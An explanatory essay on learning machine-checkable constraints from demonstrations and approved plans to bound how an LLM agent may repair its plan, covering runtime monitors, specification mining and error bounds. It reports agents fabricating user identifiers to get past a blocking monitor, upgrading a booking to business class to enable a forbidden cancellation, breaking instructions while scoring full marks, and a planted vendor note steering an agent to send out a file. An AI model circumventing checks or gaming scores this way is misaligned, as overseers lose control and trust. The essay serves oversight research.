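# Learning constraints from demonstrations and approved plans to set the limits within which an agent may repair its plan

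## Plans, repairs and the limits a reviewer approves

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model (LLM), that carries out a task by calling tools, for example to look up records, edit files, send messages or cancel bookings. Many agents first write a plan, a sequence of proposed actions, and some wait for a person to approve it. If a step then fails, the agent has to change the plan, and the approval no longer covers it. One proposal is to have the reviewer approve a set of machine-checkable rules and let the agent change its plan as long as it follows all of them. The agent's developers can learn these rules, or constraints, at least in first draft, from demonstrations and from plans that people have approved or rejected in the past. It is an open question whether such rules also work for changes nobody has seen.

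### When an approved plan breaks

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) catalogues how agents ask for approval today. The most common arrangement in commercial products is a yes-or-no prompt that can remember the user's answer. For instance, a user of the coding agent Claude Code can click "always allow", and each click only adds to what the agent may do. The research design ACE and the commercial coding agent Devin instead ask the user for a single decision on a whole plan.

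A good reason to have people approve plans is that some violations exist only in a sequence of actions, and a prompt about a single action may not reveal them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor summary totals only. Partway through, a vendor's note with planted instructions misleads the agent, which then asks for permission to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The user did want the auditor to get a report, but whether this one may be sent depends on what earlier steps put into it, and a prompt about one call doesn't show that.

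But a plan fixed in advance is fragile. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) lists the ordinary causes: a network error makes a tool call fail, a service returns something unexpected, or an early step reveals information that makes later steps wrong. The usual remedy is a re-planner, an extra call to the language model after each step that either continues the plan, writes a new one or declares the task finished. The re-planning prompt in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) lets the model either start over or continue from the last successful action. Both are repairs, which here means changes an agent makes to its plan after a step fails or the situation changes.

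The agent is now running a plan the reviewer hasn't read. If the approval covered only the original sequence of actions, the agent has to stop and ask again after even a small change, which will happen often on a bad network. If the approval extends to any plan the agent comes up with, it doesn't limit what the agent may do.

A reviewer can approve limits instead of a sequence of actions. An approval envelope is the set of constraints a reviewer has approved, and any repair that satisfies all of them may run without new approval. If the envelope does not settle a case, the agent escalates, meaning it stops and asks the reviewer. "Approval envelope" is a working term, not an established one. The closest published concept is the "delegation envelope" of *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026), the set of actions that pass all four of its tests (semantic, evidentiary, procedural and institutional).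 The agent acts on its own inside the delegation envelope, must ask at the boundary, and must escalate or abstain outside it. The argument for it is that institutions already delegate this way, by ratifying rules rather than every act. An approval envelope differs in that it has to classify whole repaired plans instead of single actions.

### How a machine checks a repair

Given the rules, machines can already do the checking. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, present a system that tests each tool call of an LLM agent against formal rules before the call runs. One rule comes from an airline's cancellation policy: before cancelling a reservation, check that the passenger has not already flown any of its flights. Slightly simplified, it reads:

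∀ c : Cancel. ∃ c′ : No-Flown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true

For every call c that cancels a reservation, an earlier call c′ to the flown-status tool (written c′ ≺ c) must have returned "true" for the same reservation.

The system keeps a trace, the recorded sequence of actions and states of one run. Suppose the agent has looked up reservation RES123 and now proposes to cancel it. The monitor adds the proposed cancellation to the end of the trace, with its result left blank, and evaluates the rule on this longer trace. The trace contains a cancellation but no flown-status check, so the monitor blocks the call and returns a message with the name of the missing check. The agent then calls the flown-status tool. No rule restricts that call, so it runs, and the trace now contains a check with the result "true". When the agent proposes the cancellation again, the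 rule holds and the call goes through, without anyone having had to foresee or approve the extra check.

He and colleagues offer two modes of enforcement: a strict mode, which is roughly a fixed plan, and a guided mode, which is roughly an envelope. In their example, a customer wants one reservation cancelled and also wants to know about another. The strict mode allows only the moves in the verified plan. At the cancelling step, that plan contains only a cancellation, so the system blocks a harmless lookup of the other reservation. The guided mode treats the plan as advice and enforces only the rules, so it allows the lookup, which breaks none of them. He and colleagues recommend the strict mode for high-stakes work, where any departure from the plan is unacceptable.

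*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that does a similar job with a different mechanism. Agent-C appends the proposed call to the trace, translates the trace and rules together into a logical formula, and uses a solver to determine whether the formula can be true. If the formula cannot be true, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. One rule prevents a shop's agent from opening an order until the agent has identified the customer by email, and requires that this customer own the order.

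A repair often changes several steps, and testing them one at a time can leave an agent with the early steps done and the last one forbidden. Some rules also require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it, and no monitor can check those rules at the moment of writing. For both reasons, He and colleagues verify the whole plan, along every branch, before any tool runs. In their airline tests, the agent wrote a new plan at each turn of the conversation. With GPT-5.4-mini and a library of already verified sub-plans, 65 of 68 plans passed verification within eight retries; without the library, 38 of 60 did. So software can verify new plans as the agent writes them, at least in a domain of this size.

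To test a repaired plan against an approval envelope, one would append the plan's remaining steps to the trace so far and check every approved rule on the result. Because earlier steps count, the test can accept a check that is out of date. The airline rule above accepts any earlier flown-status check with the right answer, however old, so an agent that resumes a stalled cancellation two days later would pass even if its last check was before the flight left.

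On 207 tasks from three benchmarks, with four language models, He and colleagues report no rule violations, while competing methods kept at most 93% of tasks free of them. The same 98 formulas guide the monitor and score the runs, so a monitor that works as designed will always score zero violations, and the result is no evidence that the formulas match what the airline wanted. The results on usefulness are more informative. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, against 56% under the best competing method. On a set of terminal, file and document tasks it completed only 18.6% without a violation, which was still more than under any competing method.

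### Why anyone would want to learn the rules

All of this assumes that someone has written the rules. He et al. had a language model draft them from written policies, then went through each policy clause by clause. This took a few hours per benchmark, for sets of 24, 33 and 41 formulas, and when they audited their results they still found rules they had encoded wrongly or missed. A few hours is not long, but they were researchers in formal verification working from a policy document, and many teams that deploy agents will have neither the training nor the document.

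In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) attribute this problem to people deploying agents in far more domains than there are experts in formal methods. A language model can translate policies into formulas, but the translations are often wrong. On one benchmark cited in the survey, 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations into a formal planning language were well-formed, but only 24.8% had the right meaning; the best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%. GPT-4o is now an old model, and Dantas and colleagues give this finding their lowest grade of certainty. Kamath and colleagues report that frontier models can translate policies into Agent-C's rule language, so translation may well keep improving, but it can't supply a rule that nobody wrote down.

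Reviewers' past decisions might supply the limits on an agent's repairs. Dantas and colleagues list acquiring specifications at scale as one of ten open problems, and the first direction they propose is specification mining, which infers rules about a system's behaviour from its recorded traces. Given agent traces that people have labelled safe or unsafe, a mining algorithm would search for formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL) that separate the two groups. LTL is a formal language for statements about the order of events. Dantas and colleagues call automated mining nascent but see it as a way to get specifications without experts writing them. Reviewers produce similar labels whenever they approve or reject a plan. Other methods use only approved plans, or infer what is forbidden from what a competent demonstrator avoided.

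### How an envelope goes wrong

An envelope can err by allowing a repair the reviewer would have rejected (a false permission) or by stopping one the reviewer would have accepted (a false block).

Hand-written rules already produce both false blocks and false permissions. The strict mode's refusal of a harmless lookup is a false block, assuming the reviewer would not have minded it. Another line of the same airline policy could produce a false permission. It allows cancellation if, among other grounds, the ticket is business class. In one of He and colleagues' test runs without a guardrail, the agent upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it, a workaround the policy does not permit. The benchmark's scoring gave the run full credit. The formal version of the rule accepts any earlier lookup that showed a business-class ticket. Read literally, it would allow an agent to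 upgrade the booking, look it up again and cancel it, unless another rule blocked the cancellation.

A false block makes the agent escalate and takes a few minutes of the reviewer's time, whereas a falsely permitted repair runs without review. Even justified blocking can lead agents to try other unsafe actions. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents handling customer transactions, in which a monitor stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly. The blocked agents made up user identifiers to get past authentication and tried other unsafe routes. This is one study with two open-weight models, and the survey again grades the certainty as very low. The mechanism still matters for envelopes. An agent finds repairs by searching for a plan that passes, so repairs will tend to collect wherever the rules have a gap.

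Learned rules can also misgeneralize, which means that a rule agrees with every case it was learned from but differs from the intended rule on new cases. In the retail tests that Kamath and colleagues use, the shop's policy is that a refund must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. One scripted customer, who paid by credit card, demands a refund to a PayPal account that is also on file. Suppose a learner had seen only approved refunds that went back to the original card. Both "refund to the original method only" and "refund to any method on the customer's file" fit those examples, so the examples can't distinguish either rule from the real policy. An envelope with the narrower rule would block gift-card refunds that the shop allows, while one with the wider rule would allow the refund to PayPal, which the policy forbids.

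Formal approval is attractive because a reviewer can read the rules and a machine can apply them exactly, so nobody has to trust a model's learned behavior. The main worry about learning the rules from demonstrations and approved plans is that the learner may produce a wrong rule, which the machine will then apply just as exactly. Dantas and colleagues use the term false assurance for cases where a checker finds no violations because it was given a wrong formula.

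### A release with five steps

In an invented example used from here on, an agent releases new versions of software that depends on a database. It has five actions: B (back up the database), M (migrate it, that is, convert it to a new structure), T (test the software), D (deploy it) and N (notify the owners). The reviewer has judged five plans so far.

| Plan | Steps in order | Decision |
|---|---|---|
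| BMTDN | back up, migrate, test, deploy, notify | approved |
| BTMDN | back up, test, migrate, deploy, notify | approved |
| TDN | test, deploy, notify | approved |
| MTDN | migrate, test, deploy, notify | rejected |
| BMDN | back up, migrate, deploy, notify | rejected |

The reviewer's real rules are "B before any M", "T before any D" and "no migration in working hours". The reviewer has never stated the rule about working hours, and every approved plan happened to run at night.

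Turning such a table into an envelope takes several steps. Someone chooses which plans to learn from and records them with the decisions made about them. A learner then works through candidate rules, which are the constraints it can express, and keeps or discards each one. Someone tests the remaining rules on repairs that no one has reviewed, and the reviewer approves, changes or refuses each rule. A checker enforces the resulting rules until new cases give a reason to revise them.

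## Choosing and recording the plans to learn from

The release table records a decision for each plan. A learner uses those decisions as evidence about the reviewer's rules. How much it can safely infer depends on who produced the plan and what the reviewer was deciding.

### Demonstrations, approvals and rejections

Suppose an experienced engineer releases the software by hand, and the agent's developers log what she does. The log is a demonstration, a trace from someone assumed to pursue a goal well while obeying the unknown constraints. If the assumption holds, everything she did was allowed. The log also gives evidence about what was forbidden. Skipping the backup would have saved time, so the fact that she made one before migrating suggests that she had to. This inference is only as reliable as the description of her goal. If she makes backups out of habit, the trace looks the same even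 though no rule requires them.

An approved plan supports fewer conclusions than a demonstration. If the approver read the plan carefully, it breaks none of their rules, so a learner can discard any candidate rule that the plan breaks. The approval of TDN, for example, rules out "every release needs a backup". But the agent wrote the plan, and agents sometimes add unnecessary steps, so the approval of BMTDN is no evidence that the backup was required.

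An approved plan satisfies all of the reviewer's rules r₁, …, rₙ, whereas a rejected plan breaks at least one, and usually nobody has written down which. Comparing a rejected plan with approved plans narrows this down. MTDN is BMTDN without the backup, and BMDN is BMTDN without the test, so the missing steps are the likely reasons for rejection. Yet the approved plans have three or five steps and both rejected plans have four, so "no release may have exactly four steps" also fits all five decisions. No engineer would propose that rule, but a learner that can count steps cannot rule it out from these decisions alone.

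If the reviewer adds a reason, such as "you migrated without a backup", the rejection no longer supports the rule about four steps. A reason takes one sentence to write and probably helps more than several further rejections. It still doesn't settle how broadly the backup rule applies, such as whether last week's backup counts. Nor does it show that the rest of the plan is acceptable, since a reviewer may stop reading at the first fault.

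People sometimes reject a plan that breaks no rule. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they step in while a coding agent works. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. The study covered interruptions of running agents, but people probably reject plans for a similar mix of reasons. A learner that mistakes a complaint about a clumsy approach for a rule violation will search for a forbidden pattern that doesn't exist, and the limits it learns may block good repairs.

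Whether a label covers a whole run or one step also matters. A whole-run rejection of BMDN could be about any of its steps or their order. If the reviewer marks D as the faulty step, the label shows that deploying was wrong after a backup and a migration. The learner has to keep those earlier steps with the label, because D is fine in BMTDN. Step labels take more of the reviewer's time, and a reviewer who has marked one step may not have judged the later ones.

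### Approval by habit

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93%. Most prompts are for routine commands, so the high rate could simply mean that most commands deserve approval.

An experiment in the 2026 post suggests otherwise. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent on a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these numbers to support a product change that replaces most prompts with an automatic classifier. The testers also had less to lose than ordinary users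 because they weren't working on their own projects. People guarding their own data might do better, but they would probably still tire somewhat.

Approvals can be almost all correct and still mislead a learner. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous, and reviewers approve about 86% of those, as the testers did, along with all the harmless ones. They approve about 9 dangerous commands and 990 harmless ones, so more than 99% of the approvals are correct. But the errors are all in the cases the envelope is meant for, and some learners delete a true rule after a single wrong approval.

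Reviewers also seem to form a habit of approving over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Between the first and last tenth of people's reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers were not just becoming more lenient in general. But Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so they can't rule out that the agents' code improved. The later approvals are sound if the code did improve, but worth less than the early ones if reviewers stopped looking, and a learner needs at least the dates to treat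 them differently.

Even an attentive reviewer can approve something they couldn't assess. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts show a command but not its effects on the user's files. A prompt to run a Python setup script looks routine, but whoever approves it also authorizes whatever code the script contains. The reviewer accepted only the text on the screen, so a learner that records all of the script's effects as approved records more than the reviewer meant to approve.

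Many "approved" actions were never reviewed by a person. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either switched permission checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. If the log records actions that ran without a check as accepted, a learner will count a setting someone chose months ago as thousands of separate judgments.

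Approvals of whole plans may be better evidence than approvals of single commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown, against 3% of prompts to approve a single command. The gap doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully, since plans may just be wrong more often, but users who reject that many plans are evidently not approving them by reflex.

### Approval of the result

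A reviewer may also accept a run because they like its result. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully review most or all of an agent's code also said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 67% among less careful code reviewers, which is not a statistically significant difference. Only 20% of all respondents log or audit what their agents do. A command that reads a password file leaves no trace in the finished code, so merging the code doesn't show that a developer accepts the steps the agent took.

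Automatic scores have the same weakness. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes a run from a customer-service benchmark in which a customer with seven flight reservations asks an agent to find and cancel duplicates. The agent cancelled the right two, and the benchmark gave it full marks because the final database was correct. A checker built for the paper found that the agent had repeatedly written to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbade. The checker also found that the agent had never looked the reservations up again to confirm the cancellations. That step came from a plan that a language model had predicted for the task, and it isn't clear that the airline would have minded the omission.

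In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined runs by three models on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated airline and retail customer service. Depending on the model and domain, 27–78% of the runs scored as successes contained a violation. The judge was a language model, GPT-5, and it counted false statements to the customer and ignored preferences as violations, as well as forbidden actions. The share of successful runs with a step that a reviewer would have refused is therefore lower, by an unknown amount. Even so, a learner that assumes successful runs followed the rules will discard some rules because an agent broke them in a run scored as a success.

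### Decisions that depend on context

A learner can also be misled by careful approvals if it applies them too broadly. Anthropic found that its automatic classifier sometimes allowed a dangerous action because the user had approved a similar one earlier. It says that "one approval isn't a pattern". For example, a reviewer who lets an agent migrate a test database hasn't agreed to let it migrate the live one.

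In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how far people's past decisions about sharing personal data carry over to new ones. They asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about which data the assistant could pass to a tool, such as a social security number to a tax service. For each item, participants chose "always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never share". To predict these answers, the researchers combined a language model that uses a participant's earlier decisions with a recommender system that draws on people who decided similarly. They tested the combined model on questions held back from training.

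| Past decisions available | Accuracy | Refused requests that the model would allow |
|---|---|---|
| none | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| from 1–4 questions | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| full history (4–16 questions) | 85.1% | 15.2% |

A history of past decisions from just one to four questions raises the model's accuracy by 10.8 percentage points. With no history, the model is right 66.9% of the time. A program that always answers "share" would be right more often, because participants allowed 69.3% of the requests in the data, but it would never refuse anything. Even with full history, the model would allow about one in seven of the requests that participants refused, and each of these would be a false permission in an envelope.

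If the model answers only when its confidence is high, its accuracy rises to 94.4%, but it then answers 25.9% of requests and leaves about three-quarters of the decisions to the user. This seems a sensible way to use such a model, and it resembles using an envelope to settle clear cases and escalate the others.

Participants' consistency varied by topic. About 85% either allowed everything or refused everything in entertainment and smart-home questions, compared with only 32–44% in shopping, finance and travel. One participant was generally willing to share data about travel, health and the home but not about money, shopping or social life, and the model predicted this person's answers with 49% accuracy. Wu, Yang and colleagues suspect that the model applied the pattern from one group of topics to the other. This is a simple form of misgeneralization, since the participant's decisions followed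 a pattern, but the pattern differed by topic.

The headline accuracy of 85.1% also leaves out the hardest cases. The researchers trained and tested the model only on "always" and "never" answers, where participants were already prepared to set a general rule. On average, these made up less than half of all answers. In the rest, participants wanted the assistant to ask again, and these decisions are the most likely to depend on context. The study also did not cover the order of actions, so it provides little evidence about rules such as "a backup comes before any migration".

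Participants also made mistakes. Nearly all of them (97%) shared some data that the task didn't need, and when they wrongly believed an item was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. A learner that matches such decisions perfectly can still learn limits that the person would regret.

Different people also have different rules. Participants split almost evenly over whether to share account credentials. Among the developers surveyed by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, differences between people explained 27.6% of the variation in how much freedom they gave their agents, compared with only 2.1% for differences between activities such as testing and planning. If a company pools the decisions of ten reviewers who each follow a consistent policy, the learner may treat their differences as contradictions or learn an average policy that none of the reviewers holds.

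### Variables that are missing or never change

A learner's vocabulary is the set of actions, objects and variables that its candidate rules can mention. In the release table, the vocabulary is five letters and their order. The airline rule about cancellations needed a larger vocabulary because it compares the reservations in two calls and depends on the result of the check. No learner could have found this rule if the log had kept only the names of the tools.

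The reviewer's third rule, "no migration in working hours", fails for this reason. Let ρ(x) be what the trace records of a run x. Any rule over the trace depends only on ρ(x), so if ρ(x) = ρ(y), the rule gives x and y the same verdict. Suppose x is BMTDN at two in the morning and y is BMTDN at two in the afternoon. The reviewer accepts x and rejects y, but the table lists both as BMTDN, so ρ(x) = ρ(y). Even with more data or a better algorithm, an envelope must either allow both runs, which is a false permission for y, or block both, which is a false block for x.

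If the reviewer ever rejected an afternoon release, the table would contain the same plan with two opposite decisions. Many learning algorithms treat such a conflict as noise and go with the majority, but it may mean that the table is missing a variable. Someone should first ask the reviewer what was different.

Now suppose the developers add a clock time to every action. Every approved plan ran at night, and suppose the two rejected plans were scheduled for the night too. The trace now records times, but all of them are at night, so the decisions contain no evidence about the daytime. Each rule in the following table, when added to the two rules about order, agrees with all five decisions.

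| Candidate rule | TDN at 10 a.m. | BMTDN at 10 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| no limit on time | allowed | allowed |
| no migration in working hours | allowed | blocked |
| no deployment in working hours | blocked | blocked |
| no action at all in working hours | blocked | blocked |

The learner's defaults determine which rule ends up in the envelope. A learner that keeps every restriction the data don't contradict will keep the time rule, so the agent will have to escalate a harmless daytime release with no migration. A learner that adds restrictions only when it needs them to explain a rejection will have no time rule. Suppose a release then stops at 3 a.m. because the database server is down, and the agent retries the same five steps in the same order at 10 a.m. The repair satisfies both order rules, so it runs without review and migrates the database while people are using it.

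Repairs are especially prone to this problem. A plan usually runs under the conditions its author expected, but a repair happens because something changed, perhaps the hour, the server or the state of the data. Variables that stayed constant through all the approved plans are therefore likely to change for the first time during a repair.

The remedy is to get decisions under varied conditions, if necessary by asking about invented plans. If the reviewer accepts TDN at 10 a.m. and rejects BMTDN at the same hour, only the correct rule in the table survives. (A further candidate, "no backup in working hours", would survive too, because both migrations and backups occur in BMTDN and neither occurs in TDN. The reviewer would have to judge a daytime plan with a backup and no migration.)

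Rules written by hand need the same variables. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, checked formal rules against recorded runs from three collections and concluded that what a trace records matters as much as what the rule language can express. Their language can state limits on elapsed time, but none of the collections had real timestamps, so those limits could not be checked. Even if a reviewer remembered to write down the rule about working hours, it could not be checked against an agent's log that had no timestamps.

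Recording more fields makes the learner more likely to infer a rule from a coincidence. If the log also holds the weekday, the server's name and the engineer on duty, the learner may propose that releases must run on a Tuesday because all the approved ones did. It still seems best to log generously and then choose a smaller vocabulary for the candidate rules, because a team can always exclude a field from learning but can rarely reconstruct one it never stored.

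### What to record

Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for each event in a trace, among them the time, the object acted on, the source of the data, the state before and after, and an identifier for any approval. They add that a field for approvals stays empty if the user never gets a turn in which to approve anything. In one of their collections the user writes a single message at the start and the agent then works alone. A team that wants to learn from approvals therefore has to make the agent stop and present its plan, at least while it collects evidence. For learning an envelope, the record should contain:

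- each action with its arguments and result, for example which database the agent migrated and whether the migration succeeded;
- the time of each action and the relevant state before and after it, such as whether anyone was using the database;
- the goal the agent or demonstrator was given, because nobody can interpret what a demonstrator avoided without it;
- the decision, whether it covers the whole plan or one step, and all the steps that came before;
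- who decided, when, and after how many earlier decisions in the same session;
- whether a person made the decision or a standing setting let the action through;
- exactly what the reviewer saw, since a summary of a plan and the full plan can deserve different answers;
- whether the reviewer meant the answer for this occasion or for similar cases in future;
- for a rejection, whether the plan was forbidden or merely unwanted, with a reason if the reviewer will give one;
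- plans that the reviewer rejected and that therefore never ran, which a log of executed actions will miss;
- repairs that ran without review, marked as such, so that nobody later feeds them to the learner as approvals.

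## Learning rules from approved plans alone

The simplest learner uses only approved plans. It starts with every rule it can express, discards each rule that an approved plan breaks, and keeps the rest as the limits on repair. If the starting list includes the reviewer's own rules and every approval was correct, these limits never permit a repair that the reviewer would have rejected, even an unusual one. Both conditions easily fail in practice, and even when they hold, the limits block many repairs that the reviewer would have accepted.

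### Elimination on the release plans

The starting list comes from templates, which are rule patterns with blanks. This example uses one template, "every y has an x somewhere before it", or "x before y" for short. The release agent has five actions, so filling the two blanks with different actions gives 5 × 4 = 20 candidate rules. A plan breaks "B before M" if it contains a migration with no earlier backup, so a plan without a migration can't break it.

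The learner then goes through the approved plans:

| Approved plan | Candidates it eliminates | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| BMTDN | the ten that reverse its order, such as "M before B" | 10 |
| BTMDN | "M before T" | 9 |
| TDN | "B before T", "B before D", "B before N", "M before D", "M before N" | 4 |

Four rules remain: B before M, T before D, T before N and D before N. The first two are the reviewer's, but the last two are coincidences that remain because every approved release included a deployment and the owners heard about it afterwards.

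Suppose a migration fails. The sensible repair is to stop and tell the owners, which makes the plan BMN. The reviewer would accept this plan, but it contains a notification with no earlier test or deployment, so it breaks both coincidental rules and the agent has to escalate. If the reviewer approves BMN, the learner adds it to the record and drops both rules.

The plans TDN and BMN would have been enough on their own, because together they eliminate all 18 wrong candidates, nine each. A thousand more successful releases would still have left the two coincidences in place.

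### Where the method comes from

Software engineers developed elimination to describe how existing programs behave. Daikon, a tool that Michael Ernst and colleagues built around 2000, records a program's variables as it runs. It starts from templates and drops every instance that a run contradicts. It reports the rest as likely invariants, which are relations that held every time the program reached a certain point, such as x < y on entry to a procedure.

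In *Mining Specifications*, Ammons, Bodík and Larus (2002) introduced the term specification mining and learned rules about the order of calls instead of the values of variables. They assumed that "common behavior is often correct behavior". Their miner cuts a recorded run into short sequences of calls that concern the same object. From these it learns a state machine, without templates, that has a probability on each transition, and it then removes the rarely used transitions. Grouping calls by object is useful for agents too, because a rule such as the airline's flown-status check has to connect two calls about the same reservation.

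Their main experiment resembles the way an approval envelope would grow. In the X11 windowing system, a written rule for copy and paste requires a program that claims the current selection to pass on the timestamp of the event that triggered the claim. When the researchers trained the miner on all their programs at once, it failed to find this rule because several programs broke it. They then added one program at a time. Whenever the current specification rejected a new trace, an expert inspected the trace and either added it to the training set or recorded a violation.

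After the first trace, the expert accepted ten more. Of these, the specification had wrongly rejected five of the first six but only one of the last four. Of the 16 programs, two had real bugs and three broke the rule harmlessly. Wrongful rejections therefore became rarer as the record grew, but the sample is tiny and the specification saved the expert only four of 16 inspections. The expert didn't have to inspect the traces that passed, so the experiment is poor evidence about how often the specification wrongly permits a trace.

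Lemieux and Beschastnikh's *Investigating Program Behavior Using the Texada LTL Specifications Miner* describes Texada, a tool that is closer to the release example. Its users can write any template in LTL or choose from 67 ready-made ones, including "x always precedes y". In one demonstration, the input is four short logs of a program that uses a queue, with four kinds of call among them. This gives 12 candidate rules, and Texada keeps four, all of which a programmer would endorse. Three require the queue to be created before any other call, and the fourth requires an item to be added before one is removed.

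A larger log, covering 87 runs of a program that uses a stack, showed a stranger pattern. In every run, a call to remove an item came before the first call to add one. Lemieux and Beschastnikh treat this order as a clue about the program and go on to find signs of a guard against removing items from an empty stack. An envelope would enforce that order as a rule and block any program that tried to add an item to a new stack first.

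Miners usually rank or filter rules by the amount of evidence for them. In Texada, a rule's support potential is the number of points in the log where the rule could have failed, and its support is the number of those points where it held. Its confidence is support divided by support potential. By default, Texada requires a confidence of 1 and no minimum support.

Support doesn't separate the reviewer's rules from the coincidences. If the support for "x before y" is the number of times y appears, since each y is a chance for the ordering to fail, then T before D, T before N and D before N all have a support of three in the release record. B before M has a support of only two, because TDN contains no migration. A threshold of three would therefore delete the backup rule and keep both coincidences.

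### Actions that no approved plan contains

Suppose the release agent can also restore the database from a backup (R), and no approved plan has ever included a restore. Five new candidate rules have the form "every R has an x before it". A plan without a restore can't break these rules (they hold vacuously), so all five survive. The resulting envelope allows a restore only after a backup, a migration, a test, a deployment and a notification. It therefore blocks BMRN, in which the agent undoes a failed migration and tells the owners.

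Approved plans will often lack the actions that repairs need, such as restoring, rolling back or cancelling, because a plan has no use for them while all goes well. A learned rule that restricts one of these actions is then vacuous, since the approved plans satisfy it only by never using the action. If the agent keeps such rules, it escalates the first time it tries to use one of these actions.

Mining tools can easily lead a developer to leave out rules that hold vacuously. Texada has an option to hide them, which is useful to a programmer who wants a short list of facts about a program. It also fills the blanks in its templates only with events from the log, so it would never produce a rule about R, the restore action, which no approved plan contains. Without a rule about R, the envelope would let the agent restore an old backup over the live database during an ordinary release. A learner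 of envelopes should therefore take its list of actions from the agent's tools and keep vacuous rules. A blunter safeguard is to add the template "x never happens". The resulting rule against R stays in the envelope until someone approves a plan that contains a restore.

### Why the errors are false blocks

Let C be the set of candidate rules and A the set of approved plans. The learner keeps the set S of all rules in C that every plan in A satisfies. Two premises are needed:

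1. The reviewer accepts a plan exactly when it satisfies every rule in some set Q, and all the rules in Q are among the candidates in C.
2. Every approval is correct, so every plan in A satisfies every rule in Q.

By the second premise, no approved plan breaks any rule in Q, so the learner never discards any of these rules, and S contains all of Q. A plan that satisfies every rule in S then also satisfies every rule in Q, and by the first premise the reviewer would accept it. The envelope therefore gives no false permissions.

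The proof uses no statistics and makes no assumption about where the new plan comes from. The plan may be longer than any approved plan, combine actions in a new order or respond to a failure nobody imagined. Misgeneralization can still happen, since S may contain coincidences as well as the reviewer's rules, but extra rules can only block more plans. The proof is therefore the best available answer to the worry about repairs nobody has seen.

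The envelope S is also the tightest one that the candidates allow. Any other selection of candidates that admits all the approved plans is a subset of S, so it admits every plan that S admits. Before the first approval, all 20 rules apply and no non-empty plan can pass, because its first action has nothing before it. Each approval then widens the envelope or leaves it unchanged.

The learner ignores rejected plans, but they can be used to test both premises. If the premises hold, every plan correctly rejected for breaking a rule must fail the envelope. MTDN and BMDN both fail it. If either had passed, the candidate list would have lacked the rule that plan broke, or one of the approvals would have been wrong.

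How many approvals the learner needs before the envelope is useful is a statistical question. Suppose the approved plans are independent random draws from the acceptable plans of some source, for example the agent's nightly releases. Call an envelope bad if it blocks more than a share ε of the acceptable plans from that source. A particular bad envelope admits all of m random approved plans with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). With k candidates there are 2^k possible envelopes, so the learner ends up with a bad one with probability at most 2^k · e^(−εm). To push this below δ, it is enough to have

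m ≥ (1/ε)(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)).

For k = 20 and ε = δ = 0.05, this is 20 × (13.86 + 3.00) ≈ 337.2, so 338 plans are enough. With at least 95% probability, the envelope will then block at most 5% of the acceptable plans from the same source.

The bound is a worst case, and fewer plans will often be enough, but it grows quickly with the number of candidate rules. Germiniani, Nicoletti and Pravadelli (2025) point out in *A Systematic Literature Review on Mining LTL Specifications* that a template with m blanks and n possible events has up to n^m instances. An agent with 50 tools has 2,450 rules of the form "x before y", for which the bound is about 34,000 approved plans. Computing time is much less of a problem. Texada took 59 seconds to mine twenty traces of 10,000 events each, with 980 kinds of event.

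A more serious limitation is that the bound covers only plans from the same source as the approved ones, and repairs come from a different source. Suppose all 338 approved plans are releases that succeeded. The envelope will probably pass the next successful release, but it will block every "stop and notify" repair, because no approved plan contradicts "D before N". The protection against false permissions applies to any repair, but the envelope can be expected to be useful only for plans like those in the record. A team that wants fewer escalations has to collect approvals of repairs.

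### When the candidates can't express the rule

When a reviewer approves an exception, the learner can lose a restriction completely. Suppose the database's owner can sign off a release (S), and the reviewer requires a test or a sign-off before any deployment. The reviewer correctly approves SDN, an urgent fix with a sign-off and no test. That plan breaks "T before D", so the learner discards the rule. It has already discarded "S before D" because of TDN. No remaining rule requires anything before a deployment, so the envelope admits DN, a deployment with neither a test nor a sign-off.

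A second template, "every y has an x or a z before it", would fix this, because every approved plan satisfies "a test or a sign-off before every deployment". With six actions, the template adds 60 candidate rules to the existing 30, which raises the sample bound from 476 plans to 1,308.

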